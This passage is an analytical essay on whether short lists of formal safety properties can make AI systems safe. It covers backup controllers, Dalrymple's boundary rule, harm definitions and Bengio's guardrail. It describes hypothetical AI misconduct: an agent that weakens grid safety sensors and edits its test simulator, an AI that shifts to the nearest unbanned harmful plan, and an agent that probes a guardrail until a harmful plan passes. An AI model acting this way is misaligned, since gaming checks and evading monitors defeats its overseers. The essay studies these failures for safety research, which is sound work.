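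Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the 2024 paper, would avoid the prediction. A biosafety board would approve sequences and sign them cryptographically, and the proof would show that the machine makes nothing without a valid signature. A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* objects that Dickson attacks a far more ambitious proposal than the one actually made, since the 2024 paper also mentions synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. Checking signatures is much more practical, but it leaves the biological judgement to the board, and the proof doesn't establish that the board is right.

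Ammann's test also bears on the disagreement about generic properties. Dalrymple's boundary rule already forbids infecting people, but a screening system couldn't determine from that rule alone which orders to refuse. Ammann's test turns the rule into something a machine could check, using a fact about infection that the rule does not contain. At least in this case, the bespoke property applies the generic one to a particular deployment, and applying it takes specialist knowledge.

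### Local rules with a smaller core

In the driving example, the car follows its full rulebook within the planned conditions and a smaller core of rules outside them. A backup system enforces that core using weaker assumptions about the surroundings. Monitors check whether the planned conditions still hold as the car drives. Seshia and colleagues had proposed the same kind of check, in which designers work out which assumptions about the environment are enough to guarantee the specification and choose ones that the car can monitor efficiently.

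Ammann's pairing of a main controller with a backup can take the form of a black-box simplex architecture. The system has to switch to the backup while the backup can still prevent harm. The proof has to show only that the main controller never takes the system to a state from which the backup could not recover, not that the main controller is always safe.

Suppose the town's pump has a float switch as its backup, which adds 15 cubic metres an hour when the tank's level is below 50 and 5 otherwise. Because the town draws between 5 and 15, this rule can keep the level between 10 and 100 indefinitely. But the float switch takes an hour to start, and the town may draw 15 in that hour while nothing enters the tank. The AI must therefore hand over before the level falls below 25.

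Each hour the AI proposes an amount p, and a monitor checks two worst cases:

h + p − 15 ≥ 25

h + p − 5 ≤ 100

If the level is 30 and the AI proposes to add 5, the first check fails because the level could fall to 20. The monitor rejects the proposal and starts the float switch. The level after the empty hour is at least 15, and the float switch can keep the level safe from there. The guarantee needs one full proof, for the float switch, and a check covering the next two hours.

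Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar arrangement in nuclear power. An ordinary control system runs the plant, a limitation system steps in to keep it within a safe range, and a shutdown system acts last. Only the shutdown system has to meet the plant's full safety target. The limitation system is still useful because it reduces the number of shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive.

One proposal for self-driving cars is to use several simple backups, each for a small set of conditions. Radar and emergency braking might suit dense traffic, while a motorway might need cameras that look further ahead and a gentler reduction in speed. A separate detector would recognise the conditions and choose the backup. Even the last line of defence is then tailored to the conditions, in the hope of fewer false alarms and less violent interventions.

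The core in these examples is smaller than the full specification, but it isn't generic, since a car can usually brake and an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. Some deployments have no recoverable state. For example, once an AI agent has sent a password to a stranger, no backup controller can get it back. A list like Dalrymple's could in principle serve as a common core beneath all the local rules, but none of the 2024 paper's examples uses one that way.

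### What projects specify in practice

As of September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* gives the budget of the Safeguarded AI programme as £59 million. It lists research on specification languages, probabilistic models and proof certificates, and a project to certify AI agents "in the world". Some of the theory projects have closed and others are still running. The programme's modelling and proof toolkit was originally for controlling physical systems, but ARIA (2025) describes a wider purpose that includes verifying software and hardware.

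Ammann wants the toolkit to provide a common foundation on which people can build and combine modelling languages for particular applications. She compares it to the relational model of 1970, which underlies most modern databases. A hospital and an airline can store their records in the same kind of system, but each decides what to record. Likewise, people could use the toolkit to state that a harmful event has at most a certain probability, but those affected would choose the event and the probability. The programme also funds work on how they should make that choice.

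The applications of Ammann's programme start with cybersecurity, for which funding is still open. Another project has modelled drug supply chains and is working with industrial partners to cut costs and deliver more drugs on time. The programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann expects the most important applications to come afterwards. Its main product is the language for writing specifications, so it provides little evidence so far about how well finished specifications transfer between domains.

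Rules that check an AI system's actions as it works show the same division. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* would apply them to commercial agents, and Bloomfield and Rushby give examples from other kinds of system:

- A conventional navigation system can keep an AI-controlled drone inside a permitted block of airspace.
- A program called REDriver compares a self-driving car's planned path with Chinese traffic law.
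- Existing engineering tools can test a design produced by AI before anyone builds it, provided it isn't so unusual that the tools can't analyse it.

In each case a separate program checks a proposed action or design against a rule. Developers could reuse that arrangement almost anywhere, but the rules don't transfer well. REDriver's rules would need revision for a car in another country, and even more for an agent that handles bank transfers.

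### Agents without a fixed context

This argument assumes that someone can define the deployment. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that frontier AI can serve many purposes rather than one specific task. An agent that organises a conference might write to speakers, sign contracts, make payments and repair the registration website in one afternoon. It may choose some of these tasks itself, so nobody can list its contexts beforehand.

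Khlaaf would reply that uses should be assessed one at a time. She considers it unproductive to presume that evaluators must first solve the problem for every conceivable task. Her approach can work if the operator also prevents the agent from doing anything outside the assessed uses. Much of the safety then depends on that restriction, which also removes some of the flexibility that made people want a general agent.

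Bloomfield and Rushby, who generally favour analysing specific hazards, concede that general-purpose AI needs protections that apply in all circumstances, and that it should meet a higher standard than any single application because it will face more demands. They consider ethical codes and written constitutions as possible sources of rules. However, a separate guard would have to understand the situation to apply such rules, and for most situations this requires another AI whose accuracy nobody can assure. They conclude that general rules can at present support only weak assurance. This is also a serious difficulty for the view that a short list of properties is enough, since a guard would have to interpret a rule such as "respect people's boundaries" too.

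The other main objection to bespoke lists is that the people who write them overlook hazards. Hazard analysis depends on skill and experience, and even the best methods can miss some. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews. A car can do this without hitting anyone, so a specification that covered only collisions would allow it.

One response is to stop trying to foresee every cause. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that sorted 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers into 37 categories. They also report the view that the category hardly matters in the last second, when a car can only brake or swerve. This resembles the argument for boundaries, in which many kinds of attack have to pass through the same final stage. But in tests by the American Automobile Association, automatic emergency braking was only somewhat effective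 against rear-end collisions and did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at junctions.

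## The case that no written list can be complete

Generic and bespoke lists both depend on people noticing every hazard, and some researchers argue that no amount of care can make a written list complete. Their reason is either that a capable AI will find whatever gap remains or that harm is too complicated for any finite text to capture. If this is true of every kind of rule, Dalrymple's hypothesis is false, because it requires a set of features that people can write down and understand.

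### Nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades, describes a problem he calls the "nearest unblocked strategy". If people forbid the plan an AI ranks highest, the AI is likely to choose a very similar plan that the ban doesn't cover.

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, illustrates this with an AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin. The programmers add a penalty for that, so it switches to cocaine. They ban every known drug, so it plans to invent a new one. They stop it from drugging anyone by force, so it plans to build a separate machine to do it. As they block each plan, it turns to paying people to do it, and then to advertising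 heroin so that people take it voluntarily. After one more ban, it goes back to helping with the rubbish. Eventually it is too capable for anyone to edit, and it works out how to make human brains release large amounts of their own opiates.

The bans fail because the AI had a reason to choose the forbidden plan. As *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* points out, that plan probably scored highly on whatever the AI was maximising, and very similar plans are likely to score highly too. Arbital compares this to people who obey the letter of the law and, when a government outlaws a profitable practice, often move to the nearest legal equivalent.

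Arbital predicts the problem when an AI searches for plans based on their results, the range of possible plans is too large for anyone to check, and people can't state exactly what they value. In noughts and crosses, a ban on the centre square has no loophole, because anyone can check the other eight squares. Chess has too many positions to check, but programmers can define checkmate exactly, so they don't have to keep patching a chess program's definition of winning.

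Dalrymple's boundary rule would do much better than the programmers in the story. It would block six of the AI's seven plans at once, whichever drug the AI uses and whoever injects it. It would not block the advertising campaign, which reaches people through ordinary perception, so at least one neighbouring plan remains open. Thomas Cederborg makes a related argument about patching boundary rules.

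Arbital recommends that an AI choose from conservative categories of approved strategies, rather than from all conceivable strategies except the forbidden ones, and it doesn't conclude that every list must fail. The pump's permitted range of 0 to 20 is one such category. The boundary rule is partly one too, since it names the channels through which a system may influence people and rules out all others.

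A commenter named Paul agrees that a system built to maximise one thing, with ad hoc penalties for bad solutions, "looks totally doomed". He therefore doubts that sensible developers would build one. The person replying to him suggests that their actual disagreement is about whether advanced AI systems will maximise anything over a large space of options.

### An objective that leaves something out

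Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a related result about objectives that omit something people value. Their model makes these assumptions:

- People value several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each.
- The attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a minimum.
- The AI's score rises with every attribute that its objective names, but the objective leaves out at least one.
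- The AI keeps optimising until its score is as high as it can get.

Suppose an AI divides a town's budget of 100 units among water, hospitals and flood defences, where flood defences can't get less than 1 unit. The town's welfare is the three amounts multiplied together, so a surplus of one can't easily make up for a shortage of another. The designers forget flood defences, so they score the AI on water multiplied by hospitals.

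| | Water | Hospitals | Flood defences | AI's score | Town's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 20 | 60 | 400 | 24,000 |
| Partway | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 1,111 | 37,037 |
| End | 49.5 | 49.5 | 1 | 2,450 | 2,450 |

The AI's first transfers help, because the town was spending too much on flood defences. But the AI can keep raising its score by moving money out of flood defences until their funding reaches the minimum, so the funding can't settle any higher. The same reasoning proves the first theorem, that if the world settles into a final state, every unnamed attribute ends at its minimum.

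The second theorem shows that the loss has no limit if pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it impossible or undesirable, and if some unnamed attribute can fall low enough. If flood defences could fall to 0.01, the town's welfare would end at about 25.

### Specifications that a system can fully satisfy

The theorem assumes that more of something can always raise the score. Dalrymple and colleagues exclude such scores from safety specifications so that a system can satisfy its specification completely, "in order to relieve optimisation pressure". If the town requires at least 30 units each for water and hospitals, the AI can move 20 units out of flood defences and stop. That leaves 40 units for flood defences and welfare at 36,000, and the theorem no longer applies.

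However, the specification also permits 69 units for water, 30 for hospitals and 1 for flood defences, which gives a welfare of only 2,070. Without pressure to optimise, the AI is less likely to choose this allocation, but it still could. The coverage claim has to hold for every system that satisfies the list, including one whose own goals favour cutting flood defences.

The pressure also returns as soon as the town wants something more. If the town asks the AI to build as much housing as it can within the same specification, the AI will spend 30 on water, 30 on hospitals, 39 on housing and 1 on flood defences. Dalrymple's cap on how well a system tries to perform its task helps here only if the system has no further aim. Strict requirements can also bring the problem back. If water and hospitals each need 49 units, at most 2 remain for everything else.

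Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. In the first, the AI leaves every unnamed attribute as it is. With flood defences fixed at 60, anything that raises the AI's score also raises the town's welfare. This is difficult because the AI must avoid affecting what they call "a presumably large and unknown set of attributes". A generic limit on counterfactual impact is an attempt to prevent such effects without naming the attributes.

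Their other remedy is for people to revise the objective regularly so that it names whatever matters most at the time. This works in the model if the AI wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up. If the AI might waste resources, switching it off immediately gives the best result anyone can guarantee.

### How much information a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) calculate how many bits of information about people's preferences a fixed objective over outcomes must contain for an AI that maximises it to be safe. Their example is a coding agent for an electricity grid, whose objective rewards fewer power cuts and passing simulated tests. Most power cuts come from protective shutdowns, so the agent makes the safety sensors less sensitive. It then edits the simulator to keep passing the tests.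 People could patch either failure after noticing it, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

Their lower bound has a simple form:

information needed ≥ D / p

Here p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. An outcome's attainability is the best chance a fully informed agent has of bringing it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face. D measures the distance between the safety threshold and roughly the level of performance an AI would achieve by maximising an objective unrelated to anyone's preferences. The bound grows as p shrinks because any one safe outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the objective must also identify alternatives. On average, an agent has to go through about 1/p alternatives to find one it can reach.

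With a threshold of 0.5, a random-objective level of 0.01 and a p of one in a million, D is about 2.3 bits and the bound is 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes. A typical phone photograph is larger. For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest terabytes for each outcome and millions or billions of outcomes. That much information would be impossible to specify, but their figures are illustrative rather than measured, and the result depends heavily on such numbers.

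The theorem also assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of every other, which proponents of a short list reject. Under this assumption, we would learn nothing about the next poisoning from knowing that one poisoning is bad. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes to share a value, and p then measures how attainable a whole group is. If the outcomes in which nobody's boundary is violated formed one such group, an AI could nearly always reach it, so p would be close to 1 and the information needed could be small.

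Marklund and colleagues think that grouping is unlikely to help much, because similar outcomes tend to be about equally hard to reach. That may be true of small groups of near-identical outcomes, but a group as broad as "no boundary violated" contains both easy and hard outcomes. The theorem therefore makes the disagreement more precise but doesn't settle it. A short list can work only if harm falls into a few large groups that people can describe.

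Their results also support limiting the AI's ability to optimise. In their model, random or simple behaviour is safe, and catastrophe occurs when a highly competent AI pursues the wrong objective. They prove that, under a mild condition, even an objective with very little information can do some good if the AI optimises it only weakly.

### Young's impossibility argument

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, goes further and argues that complete specification is impossible in principle. Young treats the true classification of situations as harmful or harmless as a random quantity, O. Its entropy H(O) is the uncertainty, in bits, about which situations are harmful. The mutual information I(O; I) is how much of that uncertainty disappears for someone who knows the specification, I. The theorem states that

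I(O; I) < H(O)

so some uncertainty always remains. The published proof is a sketch with two steps. First, harm is external to the specification, so it contains information that the specification lacks. Second, a perfect specification would determine harm completely, which contradicts the first step.

The first step assumes what Young needs to prove. One thing can be external to another and still share all its information. Suppose an official tosses a fair coin to decide whether to classify a chemical as harmful, and a clerk copies the verdict into the specification. The verdict has 1 bit of entropy, and the copy captures all of it. Information theory guarantees that the mutual information I(O; I) can't exceed the entropy H(O), but the two can be equal.

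Young's argument about meaning is more plausible. People disagree about whether "harm" includes emotional distress or lost income, and whether a doctor minimises harm by treating one severe injury or five moderate ones. If such questions have no single true answer, no specification can capture one. Young presents the consequences of this ambiguity as conjectures, and accepts that others could challenge the assumptions behind the theorem.

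Even if the theorem were correct, it wouldn't rule out conservative properties, which don't have to describe harm exactly. Imagine 100 equally likely actions, 10 of them harmful. A conservative property forbids all 10 and 30 harmless ones. Young proposes to measure safety by dividing I(O; I) by H(O), and regards a system with a lower ratio as more dangerous. This property has a ratio of only 0.31, since knowing that it forbids an action still leaves much doubt about whether the action is harmful. A property that forbids 9 of the harmful actions and no harmless ones has a ratio of 0.83. By this measure, the property that lets a harmful action through is safer.

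Someone must still show that the 40 forbidden actions include all 10 harmful ones. This is harder when people disagree about what counts as harm. They rarely dispute that human extinction counts, but are more likely to disagree about when a loss of influence becomes a catastrophe.

### Prohibitions that permit extinction

D'Alessandro (2024) argues in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* that an AI could follow respectable moral rules and still endanger humanity. He considers deontology, the family of moral theories built on duties and prohibitions, because its rules against harm make it look like the safest moral theory to give an AI.

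Many deontologists hold that the reasons against causing harm are much stronger than the reasons for providing a benefit of the same size. D'Alessandro shows that this view can imply that having children is wrong, a conclusion few of them want. Anyone who has a child creates a person who will feel both pain and pleasure. If causing pain is permissible only when the benefits are dramatically greater, the benefits in a typical life are not large enough to permit it.

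An AI with these principles might expect people to use it to settle other galaxies or create vast numbers of digital minds. It could regard its future help with this as a terrible wrong and try to prevent it. Under some versions of deontology, it might kill or sterilise people now to avoid committing more wrongs later. Under stricter versions, it could still try to persuade a small group of leaders that humanity should stop reproducing.

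Some deontologists deny that the number of victims matters morally, and one of their proposals is to choose whom to save by a lottery weighted by the size of each group. An AI following this rule would have a one-in-three chance of allowing human extinction if it had to choose between preventing that and preventing the death of half the population.

D'Alessandro's argument is about an AI that reasons from a moral theory. A guaranteed-safe system only has to satisfy properties that a verifier can check, and it doesn't derive new duties from them. The boundary rule would forbid killing people or sterilising them against their will, whatever moral argument the AI had for doing so.

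Persuasion is different because it can lead to extinction without violating any boundary. If an AI persuaded everyone to stop having children, humanity would die out even with clean water and plenty of food until the end. So prohibitions on what an AI may do to people, even combined with those constructive goals, do not logically guarantee that humanity survives. Dalrymple's short expiry date reduces this danger, since dying out this way would take many decades and people would have time to change their minds.

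D'Alessandro also considers adding absolute safety rules to a moral theory and finds no easy way to handle risk. Almost every action has some chance of causing serious harm, so a rule against any such chance would forbid almost everything. A rule could instead permit actions whose risk is below a threshold, but any threshold is somewhat arbitrary and gives no guidance when every option exceeds it, even if the choice is between a thousand deaths and extinction.

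Dalrymple's version answers part of this objection. It limits the risk over a whole trajectory, so small risks can't accumulate unnoticed. He also scores features by degree, so a system that can't avoid breaking a rule can still choose a −3 over a −90. But this works only within a single feature. Choosing between a small boundary violation and a large shortage of water would require weights that the list doesn't include.

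The boundary rule most closely resembles libertarian deontology, which is based on the idea that people own themselves. D'Alessandro thinks this family of theories may avoid the argument against having children, because creating a person need not involve using them, but he doubts that it offers a simple route to safety. It has trouble with monopolists who buy up a scarce vital resource and with hobbyists who make deadly viruses in their garages. Dalrymple's constructive goals deal with the monopolist by guaranteeing people what they need to live. By including these goals, he concedes that prohibitions alone are not enough.

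### Harm as the only property

If lists of prohibitions always leave something out, one response is to forbid harm itself. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, offer a formal definition that a specification could use. Halpern is also a co-author of the 2024 guaranteed-safe AI paper. Under their definition, an action harms a person if it meets two conditions:

- The outcome is worse for that person than a default level of well-being.
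- The action, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one.

The definition of "caused" matters. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a military drone bombs a refugee camp by mistake, while rebels nearby are about to kill everyone in it. The refugees would have died anyway, so a specification that only compared the result with what would have happened if the drone had done nothing would find no harm. Beckers and colleagues instead hold fixed the fact that the rebels didn't kill the refugees, and then ask what would have happened without the bomb. The refugees would have lived, so the bomb caused their deaths.

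Another example shows how much the definition leaves to the person applying it. A self-driving car is 8 seconds from hitting a stationary car, and the driver, Bob, would need 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into a safety fence, injuring him slightly. If being uninjured is the default, the car has harmed Bob. It has not "strictly" harmed him, because without the manoeuvre he would have had a worse crash. But Bob says he could have avoided both crashes if the car had alerted him. If we add that option to the model and accept Bob's view of his driving, the same manoeuvre is a strict harm.

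The default is equally open to dispute. A customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, but perhaps not in a European country where nobody expects one. Beckers and colleagues give no general recipe for choosing the default and consider this flexibility a strength. The flexibility is useful in a court, where people can argue about the right default. But a verifier needs someone to choose the default in advance for every context, which reintroduces much of the work that a single property was meant to avoid.

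Richens, Beard and Thompson's *Counterfactual harm* (2022) defines harm by comparing an action with a default action instead of a default level of well-being. It objects that the definition based on well-being counts some harmless actions as harmful. Beckers and colleagues reply with the example of a doctor who follows clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare, severe allergic reaction. The doctor has taken the default action, so under the definition in *Counterfactual harm* the prescription does no harm. For a conservative specification, false alarms are a less serious error than missed harms, although they also reduce usefulness.

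Adding up harm across many people causes a further problem. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) compares a policy that certainly harms one person with a policy that gives each of n people a 1/n chance of the same harm. Both policies harm one person on average, but people judge them differently. The paper discusses one proposal that gives extra weight to small probabilities.

Such weights still can't identify a catastrophe. Suppose one policy gives each of 8 billion people an independent one-in-a-million chance of death, and another has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. The first would kill about 8,000 people, while the second would probably kill nobody but might cause extinction. Each person's risk is the same under both, so no formula based only on individual risks can distinguish the two policies, and the specification would have to cover extinction separately.

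### Bengio's learned estimate of harm

Yoshua Bengio proposes having a model learn what causes harm rather than having people define it by hand. A Bayesian model weights many theories of how the world works by how well each fits the data, then estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm. A guardrail blocks the action if the estimate is too high. Since 2025 Bengio has developed this idea under the name Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. One intended use is to check the actions of AI systems that do have goals.

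Suppose an AI wants to add a new chemical to the town's water. A theory with 90 per cent of the weight gives a 0.1 per cent chance of harm, another with 9 per cent gives a 1 per cent chance, and a third with 1 per cent gives a 50 per cent chance. The weighted average is 0.68 per cent. A guardrail with a limit of 0.5 per cent would block the chemical, though it would let it through if it used only the most likely theory. An advantage over a list is that nobody had to write a rule about that chemical.

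But the model also needs a concept of harm, and that concept can be incomplete in the same way as a list. The model might give 99.9 per cent of the weight to a reading in which harm means bodily injury, and 0.1 per cent to one that includes permanent loss of influence. A plan certain to cause that loss without injuring anyone, such as a gradual takeover by an automated economy, would then get an estimated probability of harm of 0.1 per cent, and the guardrail would allow it. If the model leaves out the broader reading entirely, the estimate is zero.

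More computing power wouldn't necessarily correct this. Dalrymple and colleagues describe methods whose estimates converge as computation increases, but the estimates converge on what the data and the model's assumptions imply. They also warn that even unlimited data from most sources can't uniquely identify people's preferences, and that measures which track harm well in normal situations can fail when an AI optimises against them.

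The nearest unblocked strategy can therefore be a harmful plan that the guardrail wrongly passes. If the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful plan in 10,000, an agent that searches through 100,000 harmful plans will find about ten that pass. The agent can keep proposing plans until one passes, without understanding how the guardrail works.

A learned concept is also harder to audit than a written list. People can read a list and notice that it doesn't mention flood defences, but they can't easily find the same omission in a neural network's parameters. A developer could keep the written limits and use the learned estimate to veto anything else that looks dangerous. The veto would still need a safe fallback, like the pump's float switch.

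## Physical harm that leaves personal boundaries intact

Boundary preservation blocks more kinds of attack than any other property on Dalrymple's list, so physical harms that it doesn't block seriously weaken the claim that a short list is enough. In early 2024, a commenter on Chris Lakin's post *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* listed seven acts, four of them involving food, medicine or walls, and asked whether each would violate a boundary. Dalrymple answered for all seven.

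| The act | Dalrymple's verdict on whether it is a violation | Ordinary judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying all of a person's food sources without touching her | "Almost surely not" | A grave harm, and fatal if nobody replaces the food |
| Having a cure for a dying person and not sharing it | "Definitely not" | Not an attack, but often a serious wrong |
| Enclosing a house in concrete while someone is inside | "Probably" | A grave harm |
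| Giving someone free food that she would have bought anyway | "Probably not" | Harmless |

The verdict on free food is the easiest to accept. Dalrymple requires that the food be within the normal range of things people receive, and that the person have the usual control over whether to take it. A single gift does not make people dependent on the AI, though feeding a whole population this way could.

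### Starvation without infiltration

The toy model of Alice can show why the boundary rule misses the destruction of her food. Let V now be her bodily reserve, measured in days of food. P is 1 if she gets a meal today and 0 if she doesn't, and E is 1 if the town's shops have food and 0 if they are empty. Each day uses up one day's reserve and a meal puts one back. She gets a meal only if the shops had food the day before. So

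V′ = V − 1 + P

P′ = E

Alice starts with a reserve of 30 and a meal on the table. The AI tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the AI burns everything in the shops. In that case, Alice's last meal keeps her reserve at 30 for one more day. The reserve then falls by 1 a day, and she dies on day 31.

Infiltration is 0 bits throughout, because anyone who knows V and P can work out V′ exactly without knowing whether the shops are empty. The coin toss matters because infiltration is always zero for something that never varies. The fire kills Alice only by stopping the normal traffic across her boundary.

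Dalrymple's own definition gives the same result. His abstract model allows only the normal channels. It contains the first equation and predicts her death to the day. The model stays accurate despite the fire, so the fire isn't a violation. If the AI shot her instead, her reserve would drop from 30 to 0 on a day when she had eaten, and the model would be badly wrong.

Poisoning her dinner would also break the model, because she would eat and still collapse. But this depends on the model's definition of an ordinary meal. A commenter on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* asks which toxins, and how much of them, someone could feed a person before it became a violation. People breathe in each other's carbon dioxide, and they drink alcohol on purpose. Dalrymple's definition refers to the normal "operating conditions" of a boundary, so applying the one-sentence boundary rule to food would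 require someone to set limits for each substance, in something like a toxicology handbook.

### Walls and cures

Dalrymple counts the concrete as a probable violation because people can normally walk between nearby streets. A model of a person that includes this ability will make wrong predictions about someone who can't leave her house. He stresses that boundaries divide the variables in a causal model, not physical space, so an AI can violate Alice's boundary without coming near her skin.

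In the earlier version of the toy model, where Alice either goes out or stays home, infiltration depends heavily on the choice of variables. Normally she acts on her last intention, so A′ = V. Suppose the AI tosses a coin to decide whether to pour the concrete. If she intends to go out, the result of the toss determines whether she does, so it provides 1 bit of information about her action. If she intends to stay in, it provides none. If she has each intention half the time, infiltration is half a bit. But if A were defined as the effort she makes to leave rather than whether she gets out, it would follow her intention with or without the concrete, and infiltration would be zero.

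Dalrymple adds that if a person is already effectively imprisoned, pouring more concrete causes no additional error and so isn't a further violation. This follows from measuring only the difference the AI makes, but it would let an AI reinforce a prison that someone else built, even if the extra wall made rescue impossible.

The cure is a harder case. Dalrymple says "definitely not" because withholding a beneficial action has no counterfactual impact, since the patient would have died if the AI had done nothing. Another commenter asked whether he was sure even if the disease is about to violate the patient's boundary and the cure would prevent it. His answer has to hold even then if the rule restrains only the AI. In the later phase of Dalrymple's 2022 plan, however, the features seem to score outcomes regardless of who causes them, in which case the AI would have to stop an infection from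 crossing the boundary.

*Counterfactual harm* discusses the same issue with an example in which Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs. She hasn't harmed him, but only because she doesn't owe him any clubs, so the right default for comparison is that he gets none. By the same reasoning, an AI that runs a hospital pharmacy might have the default of dispensing what the doctor prescribed, and it would then harm a patient by withholding a drug. Dalrymple's verdict suits an AI with no duties to the patient, but not one that people have put in charge of their medicine.

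### Whether the list of needs ever closes

Dalrymple addresses the food case with a short list of constructive goals: clean water, food and a hospitable atmosphere. An earlier statement of his plan, which Lakin quotes in *Safety First*, mentions "maybe a handful of bounded constructive tasks". In February 2024, Dalrymple accepted Lakin's description of the additions as a "tractably small set".

Lakin first considered a different repair, extending boundaries to include property. The commenter who had posed the seven cases pointed out that his food sources belong to a farmer, not to him. The same problem arose under Lakin's later post *Protecting agent boundaries*, where a commenter described emptying all the local supermarkets. Lakin replied that this probably violates the farmer's boundary but not that of the person who starves. Property rights therefore protect the hungry only when depriving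 them of food also violates the owner's rights. An AI that bought the entire harvest at the asking price would violate nobody's boundary.

Constructive goals do better, but the list is useful only if it stops growing. Most of the scenarios below come from comments on Lakin's posts. The insulin scenario is an additional test.

| Scenario | Does the list already cover it? |
|---|---|
| Emptying the supermarkets | Yes, through the goal for food. |
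| Blocking out the sun | Mostly. Crops would fail and the air would cool, so the AI would have to supply food and warmth some other way. |
| Making food unaffordable | Only if the goal refers to what people eat, not to what is on sale. |
| Killing a person's family | Yes, because each relative has a boundary too. |
| Destroying the world's insulin | No. The list needs an item for medicine. |
| Isolating a person from everyone she knows | No, if she can still walk around freely. The list needs an item for company or has to leave this harm out. |

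The list does not need a new item for each new cause of a shortage it already covers. Sunlight does not have to be added, for example, because the goals refer to what the human body needs, such as food, rather than to everything that could take it away. The cases that do add items involve needs that not everyone shares, such as insulin, or needs other than staying alive, such as company.

Whether a list of safety properties that leaves out medicine is good enough depends on how much harm counts as a catastrophe. Destroying the world's insulin would kill millions of people with type 1 diabetes, so the list fails if catastrophe means mass death. It could still pass Dalrymple's test of existential safety, because the loss of insulin wouldn't end humanity.

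A commenter on *Safety First* estimated the length of a complete list by comparing it to a zoo's manual on how not to kill its orangutans. He thought the manual probably runs to a few hundred pages at most, or around 100 kilobytes, and would overlap a good deal with the edition for humans. That is much longer than a handful of goals, but a team could read and check it, as teams do with building codes. However, a zoo manual explains how to keep animals alive in captivity. An AI that followed the human edition perfectly could still keep people captive, unless the boundary rule and other properties prevented it.

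Longer lists also make it harder to satisfy every item at once. Kolly and Segerie expect people's requirements will usually conflict, so those affected would have to bargain over them. For example, a new reservoir might meet the goal for clean water but flood land that somebody else wants to keep.

One way to avoid adding needs one at a time is to forbid the AI from making people worse off. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) sets out a common definition on which a decision harms a person if and only if she would have been better off without it. If being alive counts as 1 and being dead as 0, an action with a 10 per cent chance of starving Alice, who would otherwise have lived, has an expected harm of 0.1. It doesn't matter whether the action destroys her food, her insulin or the sunlight. Kolly and Segerie give the similar example of requiring that the AI not increase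 anyone's probability of dying. This single rule covers the fatal cases in the table without listing any needs. But it requires a risk threshold of the kind that D'Alessandro criticises, and a threshold that suits one delivery van may be far too high for a million.

### Surgery, cancer and consent

The boundary rule has been too weak in the cases so far, but in medicine it can be too strong. Surgery and drugs that act on a tumour both cross the boundary, so Dalrymple's system probably couldn't be used to treat cancer.

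Critch's boundary protocols are meant to allow crossings that the person has agreed to. For an operation, this would mean roughly the following:

1. The surgeon explains the operation, and the patient hears about it through her ordinary senses.
2. She decides to have it, without anything having tampered with her thinking.
3. Her agreement sets the terms, such as which tumour the surgeon will remove.
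4. The surgeon crosses her boundary within those terms, and the rule doesn't count this as a violation.

Surgery shows why the missing mathematics is hard to supply. The patient's decision process is supposed to authorize the surgeon to cross the boundary, but a general anaesthetic switches that process off. The protocol would have to treat consent given before the operation as still in force while the patient can't change her mind. It would also need a rule for a patient who arrives unconscious after a road accident and has agreed to nothing. Most people would want doctors to operate, but a rule based on that relies on a view about what patients would want, and one attraction of boundaries was that they didn't require such a view.

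One comment in the thread raises a similar difficulty about cells. Many viruses enter a cell without breaking through its membrane, because the cell lets them in just as it lets in nutrients. The commenter couldn't say how the virus differs from a nutrient without referring to preferences. A test that checks only whether the cell's own process opened the membrane would classify the infection as consensual.

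Consent also can't help when protecting some people means crossing another person's boundary against his will. In an exchange recorded under *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, a commenter argued that killing Hitler in 1940 would have been ethical. Lakin agreed that consent removes the conflict in the surgeon's case, but said it doesn't in every case. For cases like Hitler's, he wondered whether the theory should aim for the fewest violations overall, but he disliked how close this comes to utilitarianism. Adding that aim to a safety specification would also be dangerous, because an AI that may kill one person whenever its world model predicts that this will save two is only as safe as the prediction. A flat prohibition is more conservative, even though it sometimes gives the wrong answer.

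These medical cases matter less to the coverage claim than the food case does. An AI that refuses to treat cancer leaves people no worse off, so it is less useful but doesn't cause a catastrophe. However, if developers make the system more useful by adding exceptions that let it cross the boundary, a hostile system could try to exploit them.

### Hurting Steve without touching him

Thomas Cederborg, who writes about which goals would be dangerous to give a powerful AI, describes a way to harm someone without violating that person's boundary. Bob wants to hurt Steve, whom he knew before anyone built an AI that enforces boundaries. Bob has an AI study Bob's memories of Steve, work out what kinds of mind Steve would care about, create such minds and make them suffer. Nobody tells Steve. This counts as no violation because the AI takes no information from inside Steve's boundary and changes nothing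 there.

Some people would deny that this harms Steve, since he never finds out. It certainly harms the new minds, and a rule that protected them would block the plan. Dalrymple's phrase "existing sentient beings" leaves out minds that don't exist yet. Deleting "existing" might not be enough, because the AI could create minds that suffer from their first moment, without crossing a boundary they already had.

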